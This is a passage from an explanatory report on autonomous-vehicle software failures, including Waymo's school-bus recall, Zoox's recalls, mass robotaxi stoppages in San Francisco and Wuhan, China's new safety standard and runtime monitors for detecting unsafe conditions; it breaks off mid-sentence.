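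Faster learning can make a model unstable. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), an image classifier that adapted quickly to an uneven and changing mix of categories collapsed in four of eight runs, assigning images to fewer and fewer categories. Adding a control on the mix of labels prevented this in every run. The experiment did not involve driving, but a car's cameras also record an uneven mix of objects. An hour on a freeway may include thousands of vehicles and perhaps no pedestrians, so a model that adapts too readily could be worse at recognising pedestrians when the car leaves the freeway.

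## Software faults and updates that make driving worse

A software release that brings a retrained network to the cars can make some of the driving worse. Sometimes the cause is a coding error. Driving can also get worse without one, because the new network has lost an ability the old one had or because two features that work well separately cause problems together.

### Bugs in open-source driving software

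Commercial operators rarely publish their code, so most research on bugs in driving software uses open-source projects. In 2020, Garcia and colleagues studied 499 bugs in two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. They took the bugs from commits, which are records of changes to the code, and classified them by hand. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), they identified 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 affected components. The causes included errors in algorithms, data and memory handling, and the symptoms included wrong speeds and wrong trajectories.

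A bug's cause affects how easy it is to notice. A memory error may crash a program, which the car's computers can detect immediately. A wrong formula in the planner may only make the car turn slightly too wide, and this can go on for months without an error message.

The survey also covers work by Tang and colleagues on OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that people install in ordinary cars. They found 235 bugs in 1,293 proposed code changes and 694 reported issues. About 31% of the bugs concerned the connection to particular car models, and 26% concerned planning and control. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examines how developers fix bugs in Apollo and Autoware.

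These counts are a poor guide to how often a robotaxi fails. OpenPilot has so many connection bugs because it runs on many makes of car, whereas a robotaxi operator usually has only a few models. A bug enters such a study only if somebody noticed it, and the number of bugs in a component doesn't measure how many errors it causes per mile. The findings probably apply best to the ordinary code that surrounds a robotaxi's neural networks and passes messages, reads settings and communicates with sensors, where commercial programmers can make the same mistakes.

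### How a better model can fail where the old one passed

Suppose engineers test an old model and a new one on the same 10,000 scenes. The old model fails in 100 scenes and the new one in 80, but the old model passed 30 of those 80.

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old model fails | 50 | 50 |

Each of those 30 scenes is a negative flip, a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate (NFR) as the share of all test cases that flip in this way:

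NFR = 30 / 10,000 = 0.3%

The new model also passes 50 scenes that the old one failed. These positive flips outnumber the negative ones, so total failures fall by 20.

Every negative flip is an error of the new model, so the negative flip rate can't exceed that model's error rate, which is 0.8% here. This makes it hard to compare updates whose error rates differ widely. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), a paper on language models, therefore divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. The result here is 37.5%, the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make.

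Flips happen because training reduces the average error. It does not constrain what the model does with any particular example, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out. More training data does not necessarily prevent flips. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) measures them in models trained on more data than their predecessors. An update can also make a model less robust. The new model may still recognise a stop arm in a clean image but fail when someone alters the image slightly, although the old model recognised it in both images.

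A driving model's overall failure rate doesn't show whether the new failures after an update are scattered or concentrated in one kind of scene. Suppose an update lowers the failure rate across 10,000 scenes from 1% to 0.8%, but the new model fails in 30 scenes that the old one handled correctly. If all 30 are among the 40 scenes that contain a stopped school bus, the new model fails in at least three quarters of the school-bus scenes.

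To reduce negative flips, engineers can keep the old model as a reference during training and penalise the new one for departing from it where the old one was right:

loss = average error + λ × average difference from the old model's output, in scenes the old model passed

If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A larger λ preserves more of the old behaviour but leaves the new model less freedom to improve. Leaving out the scenes that the old model failed keeps the new model from learning the same mistakes. Engineers can also look for flips on a validation set and use them to choose what data to add.

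None of these measures helps with situations that the test omits or includes too rarely. If a new release wrongly drives off while a school bus is still stopped once in 1,000 encounters, a test with 1,000 independent encounters has about a 37% chance of missing the fault. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 encounters.

### The release of August 2025

All 50 US states require vehicles to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo's software had a feature that could conflict with this requirement because it was meant to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.

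According to Waymo's recall filing, the software release of 20 August 2025, which the company deployed widely in mid-September, changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the update, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes determined that it might be obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature that moves cars out of the way had been in the software for some time without causing this problem.

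Waymo has not published the predictions. A bus that has stopped for children will soon set off again, so the new method may have correctly predicted that the bus would move but made the car act on this too early. If so, the new prediction component could have done better than the old one in every prediction test, with no negative flips, even though the car drove worse.

Engineers call this a feature interaction, in which features that each work as intended produce unwanted behaviour together. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and each combination may cause trouble only in certain traffic. To catch this fault, Waymo would have needed to test the complete driving software at a stopped school bus, in a scene where the new predictions activated the old feature. The company has not explained why its pre-release tests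 missed the problem.

The first event that Waymo links to the defect happened on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same day, which the agency learned about from the media. A Waymo car came out of a side street, stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off. The accounts differ enough that they may concern separate events. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency considered similar earlier incidents very likely.

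In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses more often and found the interaction. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The hotfix made the cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of another vehicle's way. The filing mentions other improvements around school buses but does not mention a return to the old prediction method.

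A week later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA's defect investigators whether it would file a recall for the fix. Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to file one. Recall 25E084 covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

### Violations after the hotfix

Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the school district told NHTSA that five of these violations happened after Waymo announced its software changes. But the district's list ended three days before Waymo finished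 installing the hotfix, so the cars involved in those five violations may not have had it yet.

This explanation can't account for later violations. CBS News reports that Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that on 19 December a Waymo car slowed but apparently did not stop completely while an adult and a child crossed in front of it to reach a bus.

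Between those two dates, the district had lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. "After that, they had another two or three violations," a district official told School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A session this short is useful for recording what different buses look like, but it would probably miss a rare failure. If each car had approached a bus every two minutes, for a total of 240 encounters, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 encounters would still have had about a 79% chance of not occurring.

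Less than a month later, on 12 January 2026, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that it was not facing a school bus with active signals. NTSB found that the car, coming from the opposite direction, had been the first vehicle to stop. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the assistant answered. The Waymo car then set off, and the vehicle behind it followed. If the assistant could see the passing vehicles, they may have made the bus seem inactive, though investigators have not determined the probable cause. Two days later, another incident involved a bus on a special-needs route.

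*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 23 violations by 23 January, when the NTSB opened its investigation. That makes four in the nearly ten weeks after Waymo completed the hotfix, compared with 19 in the twelve and a half weeks up to 14 November. The rate fell from about 1.5 a week to 0.4, or to about 0.6 excluding three weeks of school holidays. The numbers are small, and Waymo's mileage in Austin may have changed, but they are consistent with a fix that removed one important cause and left others.

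### Several causes of the same violation

Waymo's figures suggest that the recalled defect was not the only cause of the violations. Atlanta's schools had reported six by mid-November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*. Austin's 19 bring the total to 25, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect. Some of the other 13 may have lacked enough evidence, or Waymo may not have counted Atlanta's notices as citations. But even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the violations there remain unexplained.

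The timing is also evidence, though weaker. Atlanta's count of six violations begins in May 2025, months before the August release, but the published totals don't date each violation. The new prediction method cannot have caused any that happened before that release reached the cars.

Perception problems probably contributed, since the car in January had to send a query about the bus's signals. CBS News reported that Waymo's chief safety officer later told senators the company was working with the Austin district to collect data on different lighting patterns. School buses from different manufacturers can have different lights, and low sun or a camera's exposure may hide a flash. A car that doesn't recognise the signals may drive on, however much priority its planner gives to school buses.

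Video from Atlanta shows Waymo cars crossing a double yellow line at least three times to get around a school bus. A car might do this because it treats the bus as a parked vehicle or because it has recognised the bus and is trying to get out of its way, and an outside observer cannot tell which. The same uncertainty applies to the car that slowed on 19 December, because the recalled defect also made cars slow down and then continue.

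Better rules about obstructing priority vehicles would not have prevented the remote assistant's wrong answer in January. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus, or make the car wait until it has detected no signals for some time, though this would sometimes hold up traffic behind a parked bus.

In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the details needed to separate these causes, including the software version in each incident, any request for remote assistance, Waymo's explanation of the car's decision, and how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. With this information, investigators could compare the failure rate per encounter before the August release, during the two months the defect was active, and after the hotfix.

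### The recall query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after the company said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

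Incidents may have become less frequent after the fix even though most of them came after it. If there were 12 in the two months before a fix and 13 in the four months after it, the monthly rate would have fallen by nearly half. Waymo's fleet also grew during 2026, which could have raised the number of incidents.

Still, given the local figures, it is surprising that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix. Austin and Atlanta together counted 25 violations by mid-November 2025. According to Blad, Austin had four more by late January and Atlanta three. NHTSA's larger number after the fix must therefore include incidents from later months, from other cities or from records that the school districts did not have. One possible source is Waymo's own monitoring, which had found the 22 September event without a citation. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It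 Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has kept the manufacturer's figures and the total confidential. As a result, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents there were or when they happened.

Citations are an incomplete measure for the same reason. Somebody has to record the violation, review it and send the notice, and few school buses run during the summer holidays. But if Waymo's statement is correct, the absence of citations in autumn 2026 is meaningful. In Austin alone, cameras recorded 19 violations between mid-August and mid-November 2025. Even at the reduced winter rate of about 0.5 a week, there would be about six violations in twelve weeks of school, and the chance of none would be e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. The cars have therefore probably improved further since January, provided that Austin kept its cameras running and Waymo did not withdraw its cars during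 school hours, as it had refused to do in 2025.

Waymo also maintains that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. Its safety chief cited more than 10,000 violations a year by drivers in Austin before the district's enforcement reduced them, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. He said Waymo's cars handled thousands of encounters a week across the country. Nobody can check the comparison without knowing how many encounters human drivers had and exactly how many times Waymo's cars failed. Even if Waymo is right, the August release made its cars worse around school buses than they had been.

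### Zoox's recalls

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has a much smaller fleet, and its recalls give more detail about partial fixes. These five recalls date from March 2025 to July 2026:

| Recall filed | Unwanted behaviour | Vehicles | First event listed | Update complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Braking too hard near cyclists and motorcyclists | 258 | 24 April 2024 | 7 November 2024 |
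| May 2025 | Wrong prediction about a car leaving a driveway | 270 | 8 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 |
| May 2025 | Losing track of a person lying beside the vehicle | 270 | 8 May 2025 | 21 May 2025 |
| December 2025 | Crossing lane lines needlessly near junctions | 332 | 26 August 2025 | 19 December 2025 |
| July 2026 | Failing to detect and respond to heavy smoke | 105 | 20 June 2026 | 15 July 2026 |

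In the braking case, Zoox and NHTSA disagreed about whether there was a defect. Zoox argued that the situations were too rare and the consequences too mild, according to a chronology published by NHTSA, but it filed the recall after the agency held to its position. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions, three of them with injuries, partly to the software. The agency closed its investigation partly because Zoox's data showed that the update had resolved the problem. NHTSA now wants to examine the same kind of evidence for Waymo's school-bus fix.

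When another vehicle crept out of a driveway and then stopped, Zoox's software could predict with too much confidence that the vehicle would continue into the lane, and plan a path on that basis. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), this could prevent the Zoox car from reacting in time at speeds above 40 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, which may be why a late correction was enough on slower roads. After a collision in Las Vegas, Zoox suspended all driverless service. Two days later it resumed service, but only on slower roads until it had installed the new software.

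The other recall of May 2025 involved an incident that closely resembled the Cruise crash. An electric scooter hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco, and the rider fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that the software could lose track of a person lying in certain places next to the vehicle when it was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second. A separate Zoox system detected impacts and alerted remote staff, but the car could set off before any of them had looked.

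In the smoke case, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene, braked hard, and had to reverse with remote guidance. Zoox found no similar event in its records but still filed a recall. While it prepared an update, it strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires. The recall covers software on the road since 23 April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) leaves the cause blank, so it is unclear whether earlier releases handled smoke better, which would make this a regression, or whether Zoox's cars had never encountered such thick smoke before.

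Zoox's lane crossings most closely resemble the school-bus violations. Between late August and early December 2025, Zoox identified 62 cases in which a car crossed a lane line unnecessarily, sometimes stopping in front of oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists causes including wrongly labelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. Zoox released an update on 7 November that dealt with only some of the cases, and another on 19 December to address further causes.

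Zoox's recall covered every needless crossing of a lane line near a junction, whatever the cause. Waymo's recall covered only cars that stopped for a school bus and set off again too early, which Waymo attributed to a single conflict between priorities. A car could also pass the bus's stop arm because it never recognised the bus or because it followed a remote assistant's advice, and neither cause is the defect that Waymo repaired.

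## Failures that stop many cars at once

Some failures affect many cars within minutes. Engineers call these common-cause failures, in which a single event or defect disables many cars or components together. By contrast, a software fault triggered by a particular situation, such as a stopped school bus or a flooded lane, causes errors one car at a time. Even if every car in the fleet runs the same faulty release, each must first encounter that situation.

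Two fleets can have the same rate of stops per mile but need very different recovery capacity. In one imaginary fleet of 1,000 cars, the cars break down independently, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in any given hour. One car stops per hour on average, and ten or more would stop in the same hour only about once in 1,000 years, so a few recovery crews are enough. In a second fleet of the same size, no car ever breaks down by itself, but all of them depend on one server that fails every 1,000 hours. That also averages one stopped car per hour, but all 1,000 cars stop in the road at once about every six weeks.

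Robotaxis in one fleet share their software, maps, servers, mobile network and support staff. If one car is unsure what to do in a new situation, the others probably will be too. Human drivers can also run into trouble together, for example in fog or on ice, but each decides separately what to do, and none has to wait for an answer from a call centre.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Some had stopped in the middle of the junction, and other drivers swerved around them.

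According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may occasionally request a "confirmation check" before it goes. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested checks at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars held up traffic while they waited for a reply. Waymo did not disclose how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited, so the 7,000 crossings don't give a success rate.

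This could happen without anything in the cars breaking, because the service as a whole could not respond to so many cars at once. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

When city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. It announced changes the following Tuesday, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The main change was a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Waymo also said it would revise the confirmation checks to suit its larger fleet, improve its emergency plans with the city and update its training for first responders.

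The update makes sense because one dark signal can mean either that the power is off or that the car has failed to detect a working light. If the car has information that the whole district has no power, the first explanation becomes much more likely, and the car has less reason to request confirmation from a remote assistant. The drawback is that remote assistants check fewer crossings, although they can also be wrong, as one was at the school bus in Austin three weeks later.

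### How remote assistance becomes overloaded

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The number of assistants busy at any time is then:

1,000 cars × 1/60 request per minute × 1 minute ≈ 17

If a power cut makes each car ask every five minutes, the number rises to 1,000 × 1/5 × 1 = 200.

Suppose the operator has 25 assistants on duty, one for every 40 cars, which is close to Waymo's ratio of one to 43 in February 2026. In an ordinary hour, about 4% of requests would have to wait if they came at random times. During the power cut, the assistants could answer 25 requests a minute, so each car would get one answer every 40 minutes. It would drive for four minutes, receive help for one and wait for 35.

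| Each car needs help every | Assistants needed | Cars waiting if 25 assistants are on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | about 17 | almost none |
| 20 minutes | 50 | 500 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 750 |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 875 |

If each car requested help every ten minutes instead of every five, 750 cars would still be waiting. An operator with too few assistants does better to take cars off the road. The 25 assistants can keep 125 cars moving without a queue, even if each car requests help every five minutes. If the operator parks the other 875 at the kerb, the fleet does as much driving as before, but those cars no longer wait in traffic lanes.

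Waymo's assistants serve several cities, so during a local power cut, some assistants who normally help cars elsewhere could handle the extra requests. This would not help if the cars lost their connection to the assistants.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking the roads at 8:57 on a Tuesday evening, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The widely quoted figure of at least 100 stopped cars comes from a traffic officer in a video, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, while the Los Angeles Times put the number in the hundreds. Baidu has not said why these particular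 cars stopped or whether others kept driving.

The cars did not try to pull over, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). A passenger named Lu spent nearly two hours in the middle of the Third Ring Road while lorries passed on both sides. Lu's video showed the car's screen repeatedly cutting off calls for help, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Another passenger got through within seconds and left the car. This difference would be consistent with an overloaded call centre. Passengers told Internet Info Agency (2026) that the app still showed trips as running normally. The police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

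Many press reports attribute the outage to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud servers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 presents this as established in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), saying that the loss triggered a minimal-risk strategy of stopping on the spot. Experts quoted soon after the outage also thought a communication failure was likely, but Baidu has not publicly confirmed it. The closest thing to a company statement came from a customer service agent, who told a passenger that there was a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). As of 5 September, Baidu had published neither the cause nor details of the repairs, though Wuhan's transport bureau had promised in April to make the findings public.

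A lost connection is the most likely explanation, but a wrong command from a server or a shared error in the cars' software could also have stopped them all at once. Baidu would need a different fix for each cause. A second mobile connection, for example, would not protect the cars from a wrong command.

Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. China also stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that authorisations were in force again by 23 July. In early August, riders in three Wuhan districts could call cars again, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

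The service returned only partially. According to FintecDaily, it ran on the outskirts and avoided the busy centre, and users in one district waited a long time without getting a car. Restricting the area would probably mean that another mass stop blocks fewer people, but it doesn't make one less likely if the cars still depend on the same servers. On 18 August, Baidu added network failures, lost communication and power cuts to the risks that users accept when they order a ride.

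### When stopping is dangerous

A common argument for stopping is that a stationary car cannot hit anyone. FintecDaily reported that an industry insider similarly defended the Wuhan cars, calling the stop a deliberate safety measure. The argument is strongest on a quiet street, where other drivers can see the car in time and go around it.

On a ring road, a stopped car is more likely to be hit with every vehicle that approaches. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane and one driver in 10,000 fails to react to a stopped car. The risk of a collision is then about 1.7% for a ten-minute stop and about 18% for a two-hour stop. If 100 cars stand in such lanes for half an hour each, the expected number of collisions is five. Passengers have to choose between staying in a car that a lorry may hit and walking across moving traffic.

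In a tunnel, a car is more likely to lose its mobile signal and may have no shoulder to pull onto. At 35 mph, a car takes about 64 seconds to drive through a tunnel one kilometre long. If its software ordered a stop after ten seconds without a connection, it could block the tunnel when nothing else was wrong. A two-minute limit would usually give it time to drive out.

A stopped car can also do harm without anyone hitting it. If it blocks a fire engine on a narrow street, it delays help to the people waiting. A human driver can usually move aside when asked, but an empty robotaxi needs remote staff or someone at the scene, and a common-cause failure may have overloaded the remote staff or cut them off. In San Francisco, Waymo said it parked its fleet partly to keep emergency vehicles moving. It could park the cars because they were still receiving instructions.

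### Driving on without the cloud

A car that loses its connection still has its sensors, computers, steering and brakes. It could therefore leave a highway at the next exit, pull onto a shoulder or finish a short trip before parking, but it would have to do so without remote advice.

The earlier illustration gives an idea of this risk. If a car needs help once an hour on average and takes two minutes to reach a safe place, it has about a 3% chance of needing help on the way, so about 97 of 100 cars would clear the road by themselves. But if a power cut has also knocked out the traffic lights and each car needs help every five minutes on average, the chance rises to 33%.

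An earthquake could knock out both the power and the mobile network. In a Reuters story quoted by funkyweird's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), Koopman called the outage "a shot across the bow" and said an earthquake would have been a problem. He and another expert, Cummings, want operators whose fleets exceed a certain size to meet extra permit requirements to show that they can handle large-scale failures.

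Stopping in place can be safer than continuing to move. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman because it tried to pull over after a collision. The right response depends on what has failed. A car that has lost its connection can usually still detect a clear shoulder, but one with a failed sensor may not.

Operators can also add a backup connection, but it helps less when both connections depend on the same equipment. If each of two connections is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down at once 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each connection's downtime comes from a server that both use, both are down about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often. The server then causes most of the time when both are down, so adding a third connection through it would hardly reduce the risk.

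### China's standard for automated driving

In June 2026, China's industry ministry completed a draft of its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 cars (in which a human must be ready to take over) and Level 4 cars. The public could comment from 17 to 24 June, according to 新华网's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026). 凤凰网科技 reports that the draft requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

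The authorities approved the standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The June draft gave models with existing approval until 1 August 2028 to comply, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

In *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (唐, 2026), Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, said it requires that a Level 3 car should aim to stop at the side of the road, clear of traffic. A Level 4 car should aim for a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic, which Sun called a higher requirement. A robotaxi that halts in the middle lane of a ring road misses this aim. The ministry's summary of the final standard covers when and how a car must carry out its minimal-risk strategy, but doesn't repeat the draft's wording on lost communication.

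The ministry began work on the standard in 2025, before the events in Wuhan, so not all of it is a response to them. One of Baidu's Apollo companies is among the drafting bodies, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

If a lost connection caused the Wuhan outage, cars that met the draft's requirement should have cleared the road. Testers can check whether a car does this by cutting its connection on a test track. But testing cars one by one won't show whether 25 assistants can cope with 1,000 cars. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a method paper from the French government, counts remote intervention among the functions that contribute to safe operation. On that view, an operator that relies on remote staff should have to show it has enough of them for a citywide emergency.

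Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai's measures for driverless testing and demonstration have required one remote safety officer per car by default, or at least one for every three cars if the authorities approve, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Even with that approval, 1,000 cars would need at least 334 officers, well above the 200 assistants needed in the power-cut illustration. Operators must also send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. That is manageable for one car, but if 100 stop together and each takes a crew 20 minutes including travel, ten crews would need more than three hours to clear them all.

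## How a car detects that it can no longer drive safely

A car can easily detect a lost mobile connection because messages stop arriving. Detecting that its cameras are failing to show pedestrians is much harder, because when the software finds nobody in the image, the road may be empty or glare may be hiding someone. Driverless cars therefore need a runtime monitor, a component that works alongside the driving software and estimates whether the car can still rely on that software.

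### What a runtime monitor does

A monitor takes in sensor readings, the driving software's outputs and sometimes signals from inside the software's neural networks. It uses these to compute scores, such as the distance at which the cameras can still pick out a vehicle. When a score crosses a set threshold, the monitor triggers a response, which may be to slow down, ask a remote assistant for help, hand over to a human driver if there is one, or bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

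Slowing down is often enough if the sensors still work at short range. In fog with 100 m visibility, the lidar in the earlier calculation could detect a dark target only within 26 m. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road can stop in that distance from about 28 mph. A monitor that estimates the detection range correctly could therefore limit the car to that speed instead of ending the trip.

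### Checks on the sensors

The simplest monitors are hardware self-tests, which check voltages, temperatures, motor speeds and whether data arrives on time. They quickly reveal a dead camera but may miss gradual wear. To detect a weakening lidar laser, for example, the car has to measure the laser's output directly or check the reflection from a target of known brightness.

Checks for a blocked lens or poor visibility detect missing detail in the camera image. Mud on the lens leaves a blurred patch that stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves. Fog and low sun also hide detail. But a snow-covered field or the side of a white lorry has little detail, so these checks can fail to distinguish a plain scene from a blocked view.

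A car with several kinds of sensor can compare their readings to detect faults. If the lidar detects a solid object 40 m ahead and the camera software finds nothing there, one of them is probably wrong, although the disagreement doesn't show which. If the two sensors disagree by the same angle at every distance, one of them has probably shifted on its mount. A camera-only car can compare the images from overlapping cameras, but fog affects all of them, so the comparison may not reveal the problem.

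Other checks test whether the software's detections are consistent over time. A pedestrian 10 m ahead cannot vanish, so if the software loses track of one while nothing is blocking the view, something has gone wrong. After a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco in 2023, the software in a Cruise car tracked and classified her only intermittently. A consistency check could have flagged this.

A monitor can also compare earlier predictions with what other road users then did. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) applies this to several driving datasets. The method needs only the sequence of prediction errors, so it works with any prediction software. It models the errors as switching between modes. A change is easier to detect when the modes' average errors are further apart and the errors within each mode vary less.

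A simplified example shows how such a monitor can ignore a single bad prediction but react to a run of them. Suppose the error is normally about 0.5 m and rises to about 1.5 m when the predictions become unreliable. At each check, the monitor adds the error minus 1 m to a running total, which cannot fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches 3 m. A single error of 2.5 m adds only 1.5 m. At errors of about 1.5 m, the total grows by about 0.5 m per check and reaches 3 m after about six checks. A threshold of 6 m would cause fewer false alarms but take about twelve checks to reach.

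Such a monitor might have raised an alarm before the crash in Phoenix, where Waymo's software may have repeatedly mispredicted the path of a towed pickup. However, it can fully check a prediction for three seconds ahead only after three seconds, when a car at 35 mph has travelled another 47 m.

### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

Engineers call an input that differs from the training data "out-of-distribution". One way to detect such inputs is the energy score, which Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Energy-based out-of-distribution detection*. A network that classifies objects first gives each category a number, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. For an input *x* with logits *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, the basic form of the energy is:

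*E*(*x*) = −log(e^(*f*₁) + e^(*f*₂) + e^(*f*₃) + …)

If the network responds strongly to at least one category, as it usually does for familiar objects, the energy is far below zero. If it responds weakly to all of them, the energy is higher. These invented examples use three categories:

| Logits for car, pedestrian, cyclist | Probability of "car" | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 99.95% | −10.0 |
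| 3, −5, −6 | 99.95% | −3.0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 58% | −2.6 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so the network appears equally certain about the first two inputs. The energy shows that the network responded much more weakly to the second. A monitor that raises an alarm when the energy is above −5 flags the second and third inputs.

Engineers can choose the threshold by running the monitor on recordings of ordinary driving and finding a value that its score rarely exceeds. They also need unfamiliar examples to estimate how many the monitor would catch. A common measure sets the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then counts the share of normal inputs it also flags. A useless detector scores about 0.95 on this measure because it flags normal and unfamiliar inputs equally often, according to *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026). That benchmark tests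 detectors on systems that learn by trial and error, not on cars.

In such tests, researchers set the detection threshold using the same kind of anomaly they want to detect. An operator can't do this for an anomaly nobody has seen before, so a 95% detection rate in a test may not hold on the road. For example, Lambert and Hays's map checker was clearly less accurate on real map changes than on artificial changes like those in its training data.

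An unfamiliar input is also not necessarily dangerous. A car with an odd paint job may have a high energy score but be easy to avoid, and a detector can miss a pedestrian on an ordinary street. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore presents a method for detecting when an object detector misses something critical to safety. Neither approach would necessarily have helped in San Antonio, where the software detected the flood before the car drove into it.

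### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a dangerous situation arises once per 10,000 miles, and the monitor catches 95% of them but also raises a false alarm once per 100 miles. Over 10,000 miles it raises 0.95 real alarms on average and 100 false ones. The share of real alarms is:

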